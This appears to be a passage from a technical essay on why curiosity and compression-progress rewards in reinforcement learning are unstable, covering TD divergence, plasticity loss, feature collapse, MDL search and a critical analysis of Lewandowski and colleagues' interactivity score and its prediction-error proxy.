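An agent that builds an encryption device to earn reward has learned the behaviour its reward favours, so the designer's mistake was choosing that reward. Training can also fail when the agent never settles on a behaviour, or settles on one and later loses it, even if the reward is highest for exactly the behaviour the designer wanted.

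### A reward that changes as the agent learns

Reinforcement learning estimates how good an action is from the rewards that followed it. If the reward comes from a predictor's errors, these estimates go out of date, because the predictor keeps changing as it trains on the data the agent collects.

Suppose a room gives an agent 100 bits of reward for compression progress on the first visit, and the reward halves on each later visit. The agent's estimate of the reward starts at 100, and each visit moves it a tenth of the way towards the latest reward. After five visits the estimate is still 73 bits, although the next visit will bring only 3. The estimate takes nine visits to fall below 50, and until then the agent will choose this room over another worth 50 bits. Larger steps would track the decline more quickly, but also random variation in the reward. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective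 RL* (2020) lists both effects among the limitations of exploration rewards: agents need more data, and old rewards persist in their value estimates.

Such a reward changes systematically, but the agent can't observe what causes the changes. Creus Castanyer, Romoff and Berseth (2023), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives*, compare this to a task whose rewards differ between odd and even steps, where a policy can't be optimal without the step number as input. They add the quantities that determine the reward to the policy's input. If the reward depends on how often the agent has visited each place, the policy receives the visit counts along with its observation, and the reward becomes a fixed function of the policy's input.

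The drawback is a larger input, which gives the policy more situations to learn about. In a maze where reaching the goal took 75 coordinated actions, three standard learning algorithms came close to the best possible score only with the extra input. Results were less consistent on DeepSea, another task with rare rewards, where the researchers compared their method with training separate policies for exploring and for earning points. On the hardest version, their best agent averaged 0.42, compared with 0.10 for the best agent with separate policies. On an easier version, the separate policies scored higher, 0.95 to 0.78.

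Creus Castanyer and colleagues found compact summaries for visit counts and two related rewards. They point out that random network distillation and Pathak and colleagues' curiosity reward also change over time, but those changes come from the weights of a neural network. Giving the policy millions of weights as input would be much harder than giving it a table of counts.

A fixed reward doesn't guarantee stability either. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) discusses algorithms that estimate the value of their current policy and then switch to the actions with the highest estimates. When the estimates are approximate, such an algorithm may cycle between policies forever.

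### Small differences between large code lengths

Compression progress and interactivity are both differences, and a difference can be much noisier than its size suggests. Suppose two code lengths differ by 10 bits, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 bits. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of

√(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 bits.

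If the errors follow a bell curve, a single measurement will have the wrong sign about 36% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 bits would require averaging 32 independent measurements.

Measuring both code lengths on the same data usually helps. The general formula is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance is large if the two errors tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, the standard deviation drops from 28 bits to 9. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) uses the same idea to compare robots. It treats each score as the robot's ability, plus the difficulty of the randomly generated test, plus leftover noise. If both robots take the same test, its difficulty cancels.

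The 1,000 biased symbols from earlier show how much this can matter. One predictor gives a one its true probability of 0.9, and another gives it 0.85. The better predictor saves an average of 15.7 bits per 1,000 symbols. If we test the two predictors on different strings from the same source, the difference has a standard deviation of 38 bits, mostly because one string happens to contain more zeros. If we test them on the same string, the standard deviation is 6 bits.

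The benefit of pairing depends on the correlation between the two outcomes, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) proves for simulations that share a random seed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives an example where pairing reduces the variance by only a third when two language models answer the same questions. *Sparse mean localization by information theory* (2017) notes that shared random numbers do not always reduce variance. A negative correlation increases it, so with a correlation of −0.5, the 28 bits above would become 35.

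Testing both predictors on the same data also causes a bias if one of them has just trained on those data. Suppose a predictor gives a random black or white pixel the value 0.5, the pixel turns out to be 1, and training moves the prediction to 0.55. The error on that pixel falls from 0.5 to 0.45, but the error on the next random pixel will still be 0.5 on average, so the agent is rewarded for learning nothing. Testing both predictors on data that neither has trained on avoids the bias, but the agent has to set those data aside.

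Bhaskara and Wang tested this kind of reward in a grid world where half the cells show random pixels. The agent's reward was how much one training step reduced the model's error on the latest observation. The final error on the learnable half was 2.94, worse than the 2.35 for an agent moving at random. They attribute this to noise in the single sample and to the error after one step, which predicts the final error poorly until the model has nearly finished learning.

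The proposed remedy is a second network that learns to predict the error that will remain at each cell after training, which averages out the noise. The reward is the current error minus that prediction. This lowered the final error to 1.86, close to the 1.74 of an agent that knew the true noise level. But the second network also has to be trained, and its mistakes affect the reward. The result comes from five runs in one small world, so it isn't clear how well the method would work with camera images.

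### Predictions trained on other predictions

Temporal difference learning trains a prediction of the discounted sum of future rewards without waiting to observe them all. The training target is the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state, a method called bootstrapping.

Van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain how bootstrapping can go wrong with an example that has two states and one adjustable weight, w. The predictor gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. If the agent updates only the first state, with a discount γ and a step size α, the new weight is

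w + α(2γw − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)].

When γ is more than one half, the bracket is greater than 1 and every update moves w further from zero, because raising w raises the target, 2γw, by more than it raises the prediction. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the weight grows by 8% with each update, so a starting value of 1 becomes about 2,200 after 100. With γ = 0.4, the same starting value shrinks to 0.13.

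Updating the second state can prevent w from growing. In a version from *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), the second state leads back to itself. Each update of that state multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ), which is 0.96 for the same settings. With one update of each state, w still grows, but with three updates of the second state for each update of the first, it shrinks. An agent that follows these transitions spends nearly all its time in the second state, so its updates would be stable. At a discount of 0.99, which the lecture note uses, stability requires about 25 updates of the second state for each update of the first.

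The failure needs three ingredients, which Sutton and Barto named the deadly triad:

- bootstrapping
- function approximation, in which states share weights, so that changing one prediction changes others
- off-policy data, whose mix of states differs from what the policy under evaluation would produce

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of these are safe together, but all three permit divergence. The survey uses this to explain the success of TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program that used only the first two, since it learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the divergence to the lack of a fixed objective. Bootstrapping methods typically don't minimise one, so their total error need not fall.

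A complexity estimate based on squared TD errors would have the same problem. In the two-state example, the TD error after 100 updates is 0.8 × 2,200, or about 1,760, and its square is about 3 million. Yet the agent has seen only zeros, which are almost as simple as data can be. Replayed experience is off-policy because the agent collected it under older policies.

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how common the problem is in practice in neural networks learning 57 Atari games. They tried 336 combinations of settings per game, with three runs of each. Their limits on rewards meant that no true value could exceed 100, so they counted any run with a larger estimate as "soft divergence". This occurred in 61% of runs with ordinary Q-learning, a bootstrapping method that assumes the agent will take the best-looking action next. Estimates often passed a million, but they usually came back down,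 and no run diverged without limit. The two-state example behaves the same way if it is given a second adjustable weight: its values grow at first, then converge to zero. Even temporary divergence would affect an agent rewarded for these errors, because its rewards would be meaningless until the estimates came back down.

The usual remedy is to calculate targets from an older copy of the network, updated only occasionally. Runs with such a copy were the most stable in the Atari tests, but in the two-state example the copy only slows the divergence. It also makes the targets out of date. Counting several real rewards before bootstrapping also helped, but made the targets noisier. Larger networks were less stable, contrary to what the researchers expected.

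Methods with guarantees have drawbacks too. Residual gradient methods minimise a fixed error and converge, but to a different answer from ordinary TD learning. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (2024) names gradient TD and emphatic TD as the two main solutions for evaluating a policy from off-policy data. Emphatic TD gives some updates more weight than others. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, show that this can make the expected update stable for linear predictors. A stable expected update doesn't rule out large swings in a single run.

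### Predictors that stop learning

A neural network that trains for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning anything new, a problem known as loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues (2024) helped establish the problem through experiments and found that linear networks do not suffer from it. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) distinguishes two forms of the problem, failing to fit new training data and fitting it but doing badly on unseen data.

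A predictor that has lost plasticity gives a higher complexity estimate than a new predictor would for the same data. The Krichevsky-Trofimov rule, starting fresh, encodes a string of 1,000 ones in about 6 bits. A predictor that had stopped learning and gave each symbol a probability of one half would need 1,000 bits. An agent rewarded for high prediction error might then stay with the ones indefinitely. An agent rewarded for progress would get no reward from them and might leave, even though the pattern is easy to learn.

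Researchers have proposed several causes. *FIRE* (2026) lists warning signs including neurons that no longer respond to any input, features that lose variety, and weights that keep growing. Growing weights slow learning because the same update makes a smaller relative change. Adding 0.01 to a weight of 0.1 changes it by 10%, but adding it to a weight of 10 changes it by only 0.1%. The 2025 grokking paper finds that raising the learning rate again can restore much of the network's ability to learn new features.

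Other remedies reset some of the weights, penalise weights that move far from their starting values, or use different activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's layers. Resetting can erase what the network has learned, and an agent that measures progress only on recent data could then earn the same reward again by relearning it. Linear networks avoid the problem but can't represent nonlinear patterns. Lewandowski and colleagues suspect that loss of plasticity contributed to the failure of a nonlinear policy trained to seek interactivity.

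The severity of plasticity loss depends on how abruptly the data change. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that earlier studies exaggerated the problem by switching tasks abruptly. Plasticity loss was less severe when the change was gradual, and blending old and new tasks helped even when the change was sudden. These results may not help with a curious agent, because it causes abrupt changes itself whenever it exhausts one source of data and moves to another, and blending would delay its adaptation to the new source.

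Loss of plasticity is also hard to measure, since a rising error on new data might mean either that the predictor has lost plasticity or that the data are harder. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) therefore tests whether a model that has trained for a long time can still improve on a new kind of data within a fixed training budget. It does not rely on errors recorded as each task arrives, because those are comparable only if all tasks are equally difficult. An agent can't separate the two explanations using its errors alone. Comparing its predictor with a newly initialized copy on the same data would help, though this requires training the copy.

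### Features that shrink to a constant

If a predictor forecasts learned features of the next observation, training can reduce its error by changing the features instead of improving the forecast. Constant features give zero error on any data, but *Latent Representation Prediction Networks* (2020) points out that they are useless for planning because they make all states look alike.

Gradient training can reduce prediction error by shrinking the learned features, even when the data remain unpredictable. Suppose each observation x is a fair coin flip, recorded as +1 or −1, the feature is c times x, and the predictor forecasts the next feature as p times the current one. Past flips don't help predict the next, so the best p is 0 and the expected squared error is c². Gradient descent on this error moves c towards zero. With a step size of 0.05, each update shrinks c by 10%, so c falls from 1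 to 0.005 after 50 updates. The measured error is then almost zero, although the flips are still random.

A common remedy is the semi-gradient, which treats the next feature as a fixed target when it calculates the update. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves, for an idealised algorithm, that this prevents collapse if the predictor is also optimal for the current features at every step. In its experiments, features began to collapse when the researchers removed either condition. The coin gives the same result:

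| How training changes the features | Predictor | c after 50 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | optimal, p = 0 | 0.005 |
| Semi-gradient | not yet trained, p = 0.5 and held there | 0.28 |
| Semi-gradient | optimal, p = 0 | 1 |

Keeping the predictor close to optimal takes extra training after each change in the features, and a large network may never be exactly optimal.

Other methods also require the features to stay varied. A sphering layer rescales them to a fixed variance, a contrastive loss penalises different observations for having similar features, and a reconstruction loss requires the network to recover the observation from them. Each can reintroduce noise that the features were meant to exclude, since static is varied and reconstructing a screen of it means keeping every pixel. The extra terms also need adjusting for the environment. *Disentangled (Un)Controllable Features*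 (2022) used a contrastive loss in its mazes, but had to add a second one when the number of possible mazes became nearly infinite. Random network distillation avoids collapse because its target features never change, but its errors don't measure complexity.

### Shorter codes that fit the data worse

Instability can arise without a neural network, noise or a changing reward. *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* (Adriaans and Vitányi, 2009) studies a search for the shortest two-part code, which describes a model and then the data given that model. The data stay fixed, and the search replaces its current model only when it finds one with a shorter total code length. Adriaans and Vitányi prove that the models can still alternate between fitting the data well and fitting them badly.

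As in the definition of sophistication, a model fits well if the data are typical of it. The misfit is the number of bits the code uses for the data minus the complexity of the data given the model.

Their example uses finite automata, simple machines that read a string and accept or reject it. Take all strings of 20 bits with an even number of ones, about 524,000 strings, and let the data be the first half of them in alphabetical order. One automaton stores every string in the data. Its description takes about 20 million bits, but it fits perfectly because it accepts the data and nothing else. Another automaton has only two states and checks whether the number of ones is even. With this one, the total code length falls to about 524,000 bits, nearly all used to specify which half of the accepted strings is in the data. A few instructions could have specified that half, so the misfit rises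 from about zero to about 524,000 bits.

If the data had been a random half of the even strings, the code would have shortened by the same amount and the fit would have stayed good. The fall in code length therefore doesn't reveal whether the fit has improved. An agent rewarded for compression progress would receive more than 19 million bits in both cases. (A separate proof in *Approximation of the Two-Part MDL Code* uses a string of n bits in three equal parts and gives one part a complexity of 4n/9. That is more than a string of n/3 bits can have, so the automata are the better evidence.)

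Adriaans and Vitányi find that the fit always improves if the new code is shorter than the old one by more than the slack in the old model's description plus a small logarithmic term. In the example, the stored list had a slack of nearly 20 million bits, since a short program could have generated it. No algorithm can check this condition in general, because the slack depends on the model's exact complexity.

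The other remedy is to continue the search. An exhaustive search through all programs up to a given length eventually reaches the shortest two-part code, whose model has almost the best possible fit for that length. But, as with the search for K, there is no way to tell when it has finished. Adriaans and Vitányi add that shortening codes often produces better models of real data, which they attribute to special properties of the data or of the models considered.

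## What happened when one algorithmic objective was turned into prediction errors?

Lewandowski and colleagues defined interactivity using exact Kolmogorov complexity and proved bounds on it. They then replaced Kolmogorov complexity with prediction errors and trained agents on the resulting objective, so we can compare the behaviour that scores well under the original definition with the behaviour the agents learned.

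### An agent inside its environment

The paper starts from the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is too large for any agent to learn one best way of behaving, so agents do better if they keep adapting. Earlier work modelled this by restricting the agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues object that these restrictions are ad hoc and can limit the gains from building larger agents. In their version, the environment simulates the agent as a part of itself, so an agent of any size is smaller than its environment.

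Their example of a suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any computer program, so a finite patch of cells can act as an agent. The example is meant to show that such environments exist, not to suggest a practical way to build agents. The environment itself then serves as the universal machine for measuring K.

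The agent's behaviour at each step is its observation together with its action. Its interactivity over a horizon of T steps is

K(next T steps) − K(next T steps | all earlier steps).

Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures "a capability for continually adaptive behaviour". They call this a speculative and philosophical thesis.

An agent that replays a recording is a problem for the thesis. Suppose it stores 500,000 coin flips and outputs them over and over. After the first pass, its interactivity over the next 500,000 flips is about 500,000 bits, as in the earlier example of coin flips and their copy, even though the agent never learns anything.

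### How far the proofs go

The first theorem bounds interactivity on both sides by the agent's capacity C, which is roughly the amount of information its internal state can hold:

αC − constant < highest interactivity ≤ C + constant,

where α is a fraction below 1.

The proof of the upper bound has two steps. The first is that interactivity can't exceed the complexity of the future behaviour, because the term subtracted from that complexity is never negative. The second is the claim that the complexity can't exceed the agent's capacity, because the agent generates the behaviour. This second step fails if any observations come from outside the agent, since the definition counts observations as part of the behaviour.

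An agent that outputs zero whatever its camera records needs almost no capacity. Suppose the camera records a million coin flips, then the same sequence again. Halfway through, the future has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short instruction describes it given the past. The agent's interactivity is therefore about a million bits. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge in an informal explanation before the proof that future behaviour also depends on a region of the environment that grows with the horizon, but they leave this out of the formal argument.

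The upper bound holds for an agent that observes only its own actions, because a description of the agent and its current state is enough to generate the future, apart from a few bits for the number of steps. Only a weaker bound holds for an agent with outside observations, because capacity doesn't limit how much the world repeats itself. The complexity of that agent's future actions, given its future observations, is at most about C.

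The proof of the lower bound uses an agent that stores part of its history and simulates a smaller agent with its remaining capacity. It searches all possible futures for actions that are hard to describe alone but easy to describe given the stored history. The proof gives the resulting interactivity but doesn't show that the search finds such actions. The agent with the recording gives a simpler argument. If random flips fill half its capacity and the horizon is long enough to play them all, its interactivity is about half its capacity. The lower bound is therefore correct, but an agent can reach it without learning.

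### From programs to squared errors

To get a number that an agent can compute, Lewandowski and colleagues measure complexity by the prediction error that remains when the reference machine is limited. The agent is a limited machine, so they use its own predictor. They train this predictor by temporal difference learning to forecast the discounted sum of the agent's future behaviour, and replace interactivity with

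Σ [(frozen predictor's TD error)² − (updating predictor's TD error)²],

summed over the next T steps. At the start of the T steps the two predictors are identical copies of the current one. One copy then stays fixed, while the other keeps learning.

| In the definition | In the computable score |
|---|---|
| Shortest program on a universal machine | The agent's own predictor |
| Length in bits | Sum of squared TD errors |
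| Description without the past | Errors of a frozen copy of the current predictor |
| Description given the past | Errors of a copy that keeps learning |

Squared errors depend on the scale of the data, so an agent could raise this score just by making its actions larger. The policy in the experiment therefore has to rescale each action to a fixed average size.

The frozen copy changes the meaning of the score more than the other replacements do. In the definition, the first program gets no information about the past, but the frozen copy has already learned from all of it. Lewandowski and colleagues call it "one convenient choice" of reference. Both terms now depend on the past and differ only in whether the predictor learns during the next T steps. The score therefore measures how much learning will help over that period, which is closer to learning progress than to past-future information.

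The interactivity score also resembles a measure of how well a neural network can still learn. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), plasticity is the fraction of a network's initial loss that a fixed number of training steps can remove. Dividing the interactivity score by the frozen predictor's error would give a similar fraction, though the plasticity test uses a fixed set of probing data and the agent here chooses its own data.

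The score avoids two of the problems with differences described earlier, because both copies predict the same actions and the updating copy predicts each action before training on it.

### Where the score and the definition disagree

The score and the exact interactivity can disagree when an agent replays a recording. Suppose each action is a list of 1,000 values, each +1 or −1, and the agent cycles through 500 such actions chosen by coin flips. A linear predictor with 1,000 inputs can store the whole cycle, because random lists like these are almost certainly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Once it has stored the cycle, both copies of the predictor make no errors and the score is zero. The exact interactivity is about 10,000 bits, because the next ten actions have a complexity of about 10,000 bits without the past and almost none with it.

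A clock hand of length 1 can produce the opposite disagreement. The hand turns once per step, each time by 5 degrees more than the last. The predictor stores one angle, the latest turn, and predicts that the next turn will be the same. To keep the arithmetic simple, set the discount to zero, so that only the next position is predicted. The updating copy is wrong by 5 degrees at every step, while the frozen copy's error starts at 5 degrees and grows by 5 each step, reaching 50 on the tenth. Over ten steps, the squared distances between predicted and actual positions add up to about 2.8 for the frozen copy and 0.1 for the updating one.

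The score is therefore 2.7, and learning removes about 97% of the frozen copy's error. The agent can earn this score every ten steps as long as the hand keeps turning. Yet a few instructions, a starting angle, and the size of the first turn describe the entire motion, so its exact interactivity is tiny.

| Behaviour | Exact interactivity over ten steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same action every time, already learned | next to nothing | 0 |
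| New coin flips at every step | about 0 | about 0, or slightly negative |
| Cycle of 500 random actions, already learned | about 10,000 bits | 0 |
| Clock hand with growing turns | at most a short program | 2.7 |

The score agrees with the definition for constant actions and for noise, so an agent that tries to increase it has no reason to produce noise. The score can be slightly negative for noise because learning from random actions makes the next predictions a little worse.

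A baseline predictor that started from untrained weights would come closer to the definition, if both predictors could learn during the ten steps. On the random cycle, an untrained predictor with all weights at zero would have a squared error of about 1,000 per action, or 10,000 in total, while the trained one would have none. If the actions were all the same, a suitable step size would let the untrained predictor learn them after one example, so its total error would be 1,000. The random cycle would then score ten times as much as the constant action. But the constant action should score almost zero, and over such a short horizon, the error from starting untrained would make up a large part of many scores.

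### Does the agent have to keep learning?

According to a second theorem, capacity limits an agent that maximises the computable score, and the agent does worse if it stops learning.

To show that capacity limits the agent, the proof relies on the claim that if the frozen predictor makes any errors, the exact complexity of the behaviour must be about as large as the agent's capacity. The clock hand is a counterexample, because the frozen predictor has an error of 2.8 on it, but the complexity of the hand's behaviour stays tiny no matter how large the agent is.

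If the predictor stops learning, the two copies stay identical, so the formula gives a score of zero. According to the proof, if the policy stops learning, its actions become predictable and the predictor could converge on them, leaving nothing more to learn. But the predictor might not converge. A fixed policy can keep the clock hand moving forever if each action also records the size of the current turn. A predictor that stores only the latest turn would then have to keep adjusting, and the policy would keep scoring 2.7.

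*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues more broadly that in lifelong learning, an agent may spend a finite time learning a general procedure for adapting, then apply it with fixed parameters. Whether this counts as continued learning depends partly on which of the agent's changing quantities we include in its description. The agent with the recording has to keep track of its place, so its internal state never stops changing, but few people would call that learning.

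### The experiment

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the score on an agent that observes only its own previous action. The environment supplies no observations or rewards. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the predictor is a single matrix of weights, which they chose because linear predictors are more stable under temporal difference learning. The policy is a neural network with up to four layers. Each step of training works as follows:

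1. The policy generates a sequence of ten future actions.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor and an updating copy each predict the sequence.
3. The policy's weights take one gradient step towards a higher score.
4. The agent takes one action with the new policy, and its actual predictor trains on that action once.

The policy therefore has to find actions that the predictor can't yet predict but could soon learn to. Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear policy networks, whose layers only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, with networks that also applied ReLU between layers to replace negative numbers with zero.

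The linear policy maintained its score throughout training. Its actions followed a drifting wave that a fixed linear predictor could track for a short stretch, but tracking it for longer required a predictor that kept updating. The ReLU policy's score collapsed, and its actions showed no predictable structure.

The wave closely resembles the clock hand, so training on the score led the agent to the kind of behaviour on which the score and the definition differ. An agent that maximised exact interactivity over the same horizon would have more reason to repeat a long random recording.

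Making the linear network wider raised its score slightly, and making it deeper raised it a lot, though the score also oscillated more. Lewandowski and colleagues describe this as a benefit of greater capacity, but stacking linear layers doesn't let a network represent new functions, because the layers' matrices multiply into a single matrix. Depth does make the network change faster. If four weights of 1 are multiplied together and each rises by 0.01, their product rises by about 0.041, compared with 0.01 for a single weight. Lewandowski and colleagues also say that added width and depth let the policy change its linear function more quickly, so a one-layer network with a larger step size might gain much of the same benefit.

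NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, selected the paper as a spotlight in 2025, and Lewandowski and colleagues posted it online that December. Their graphs include error bars but no statistical test. They also caution that the usual ways of tuning training settings may not suit an agent that never stops learning, which makes it hard to compare the two policies fairly. The experiments should be easy to repeat because the code is public and they take less than a day on a modern graphics processor. But as of October 2026, no independent replication, published critique or revised version appears to exist. Only one later work appears to cite the paper, *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a roadmap for mobile agents that improve themselves.

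### Why did the ReLU policy collapse?

Any number x equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), so a ReLU network with twice as many hidden units can copy a linear network exactly. Unless its hidden layers were too narrow, the ReLU policy could therefore have represented the same wave, and the collapse must have come from training.

Lewandowski and colleagues suggest loss of plasticity as one cause, but the evidence is indirect. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that abrupt changes in the data make plasticity loss worse, and here the policy controls how abruptly its own data change.

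*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) tested agents on navigation and control tasks that changed smoothly, in some cases following sine waves. The results suggested that performance fell mainly because the agents forgot what they had learned earlier, rather than because they had too little plasticity. Those agents used a different learning method from the ReLU policy, so this doesn't establish what happened to that policy.

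Lewandowski and colleagues warn that unstable training could also partly explain the difference between the linear and ReLU policies. The score depends on the policy's weights both through the actions and through what the updating predictor learns from those actions. Improving the policy therefore requires a meta-gradient, a gradient that passes through the predictor's learning process, to calculate how a small change in the policy's weights would affect the predictor's later updates. With four layers applied over ten steps, this calculation has an effective depth of 40 layers, which can make training unstable.

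Such a gradient can be very sensitive to how much each layer scales it. If each of 40 layers multiplies it by 1.1, it grows 45-fold, and if each multiplies it by 0.9, it shrinks to about 1.5% of its original size. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) also reports that meta-gradients calculated through long computations tend to be noisy because they explode or vanish. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports that methods based on automatic differentiation, the standard way to calculate gradients, often suffer from numerical instability and overflow.

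*Greedy dynamical meta-learning* (2026) goes further and concludes that gradient descent is unfit to produce learning systems. It borrows the predictability horizon from chaos theory, where small differences grow until long-range prediction fails. The horizon is roughly one divided by the rate of exponential growth, so growth of 10% per layer gives a horizon of about ten layers, a quarter of the effective depth of 40 in this experiment. But the linear policy trained successfully at that same depth, with four layers over the same ten steps, so depth alone is not enough to cause a collapse. The nonlinear steps between layers must matter too, perhaps because they make the gradient change more sharply as the weights move.

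Longer horizons would make the problem harder and require more computation. Lewandowski and colleagues estimate that the computation grows in proportion to the horizon times the square of the network's depth, so doubling both multiplies it by eight. They suggest approximations that avoid computing the full meta-gradient.

### One short program generates the whole run

The agent receives no outside data, so its training program and random seed determine everything it does, provided the computer's arithmetic is repeatable.

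Suppose a self-contained version of the program takes 50,000 bits and the seed takes 32. If each action consists of 1,000 32-bit numbers, a million actions take 32 billion bits to store directly. Their exact complexity is at most about 50,100 bits, including the bits needed to specify the number of steps. The same limit applies to any ten consecutive actions, which take 320,000 bits to store directly, because a program can rerun the training up to that point and print the next ten. Interactivity can't exceed the complexity of the future behaviour, so it stays below this limit too. Running for a billion steps instead of a million would raise the limit by only about ten bits.

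Larger networks don't raise the limit on exact interactivity much either. Going from one million weights to four million changes only a few digits in the program, because the seed generates all the starting weights and training determines the rest. The theorem's lower bound allows interactivity to grow with capacity, but only for an agent whose internal state contains that much incompressible information. No agent in this experiment does, so the higher scores of deeper networks are not evidence of higher exact interactivity. The linear and ReLU runs also have nearly the same limit, though only one of the two policies sustained its score.

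### The case for an agent-relative measure

The agent's predictor can't use this short description, because it would have to work out the training program and seed from the actions and then repeat the entire run. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that complexity should be relative to what the agent can predict, because an agent inside the world never has the unlimited computing power that K assumes. A linear predictor has to keep learning to predict a drifting wave, even if a short program describes the wave.

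For testing continual learning, the prediction-error score is in some ways better than exact interactivity, the quantity it replaces. An agent that replays a random recording can have high exact interactivity without learning anything, but its prediction-error score falls to zero once the predictor has learned the recording. The score is also zero if the agent produces only noise or its predictor has stopped learning. The test becomes harder as the agent improves, because the policy keeps searching for actions that the current predictor can't predict. An ordinary benchmark can stop testing continual learning, as *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* points out, because an agent may eventually handle every permitted variation without learning from new experience.

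Measures based on Shannon information are also possible. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's plasticity by how much its observations influence its later actions, using directed information, a version of mutual information for time-ordered sequences. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) studies this measure for a single agent in a particular environment. But directed information requires probabilities. In a deterministic run with a known seed, every action has probability 1, so the directed information is zero no matter how much the agent adapts. Lewandowski and colleagues' score avoids this problem because they can calculate it from a single sequence.

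An agent-relative score is harder to compare between agents. If the predictor also tracked how much the clock hand's turn grows, it would forecast every position correctly, and the score for the same motion would drop from 2.7 to zero because the predictor had less left to learn. This is less of a problem within the experiment, where all the policies faced the same kind of linear predictor, than for a broader claim about learning. Lewandowski and colleagues further speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity can learn any behaviour with the same level or less, including behaviour that maximises an ordinary reward. If interactivity means the computable score, a behaviour's level depends on the predictor used to measure it. If it means the exact quantity, the agent that replays its recording would count as able to sustain that level, although it can't learn any other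 behaviour.

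## When does the proxy still follow the target, and is the exact target the right one?

A prediction-error score and exact complexity rank the clock hand and the replayed recording in opposite orders. On other data the two measures stay close, and several theorems guarantee this, each under an assumption about where the data come from. An agent that chooses its own data may break that assumption.

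### Good predictors are right on average

Suppose a computable source produces each string x with probability f(x), and H is the source's entropy. Grünwald and Vitányi prove that

0 ≤ average K(x) − H ≤ K(f) + c,

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f, and c is a constant. The upper limit follows from the earlier bound on K(x), which adds a predictor's log loss to the length of its description and holds for every string. The lower limit holds only for the average. Shortest programs form a code in which no codeword is the start of another, and the average length of such a code can't be less than the entropy.

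An imperfect predictor's average log loss is H + D, where D is the KL divergence, the average number of extra bits it uses because its probabilities are wrong. Average K is at least H, so on average the log loss exceeds K by at most D. In the earlier example, a predictor that gave a one a probability of 0.85 instead of the true 0.9 used 15.7 extra bits per 1,000 symbols, so its average slack on strings of that length is at most 15.7 bits.

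The slack can be much larger on a single string, as it was for the 900 ones followed by 100 zeros, but the source produces that string with probability only 2^(−469).

Log loss can also be far below K if f is complicated. The missing bits are then in f, as they were in the predictor that had memorised its coin flips. The same thing partly happens in a video game with hand-drawn maps. Once an agent's predictor has learned the maps, its loss on them is close to zero, even though any program that draws them is long.

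The theorem also does not account for computing time. The cipher stream with a random key comes from a simple source with an entropy of at most 256 bits, but for any predictor we could run, D is about as large as the stream's length.

### Solomonoff's bound on prediction error

Solomonoff's universal predictor, M, averages over all computable sources and gives simpler ones more weight. For a binary source with a program of k bits, he proved that

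expected total of (M's probability of a 0 − true probability of a 0)² ≤ k ln √2 + c,

as Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. The total covers an infinite sequence, and ln √2 is about 0.35. If the source's program takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347 plus the constant, so over a million predictions the average squared error is no more than about 0.00035. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a limit twice as large, k ln 2, because it adds the squared errors for both symbols, and with only two symbols these are equal.

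M is uncomputable, but similar bounds hold for ordinary mixtures of predictors. If a mixture gives the true source weight w, its total expected error is at most ln(1/w), according to *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* extends such results to any class of sources and any weights. If we mix 1,000 working predictors with equal weights, the mixture gives every string, whatever produced it, at least a thousandth of the probability that the best predictor for that string gives it. The mixture's code is therefore at most 10 bits longer than that predictor's. But the mixture has little slack only if one of the 1,000 predictors does.

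These bounds are much weaker if we care about only some of the symbols. In the sequence 00 11 00 00 11, the second bit of each pair is predictable even if the first is random. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that M's total squared error on bits fixed by a computable pattern is finite, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program. For a 20-bit program it is about 10^17, multiplied by an unknown constant. For some patterns, the total unsquared error grows without limit, though very slowly.

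### A code length that is rarely far off

*A Safe Approximation for Kolmogorov Complexity* (Bloem, Mota and colleagues, 2014) constructs a computable estimate of K for data from a restricted class of sources. In the paper, an estimate is safe if the probability that it exceeds K(x) by k bits or more shrinks exponentially as k grows.

The construction starts with a model class, a list of machines that a program can enumerate. We use coin flips to pick a machine, feed it more coin flips as its program, and let m(x) be the probability that it prints x. The estimate is −log m(x).

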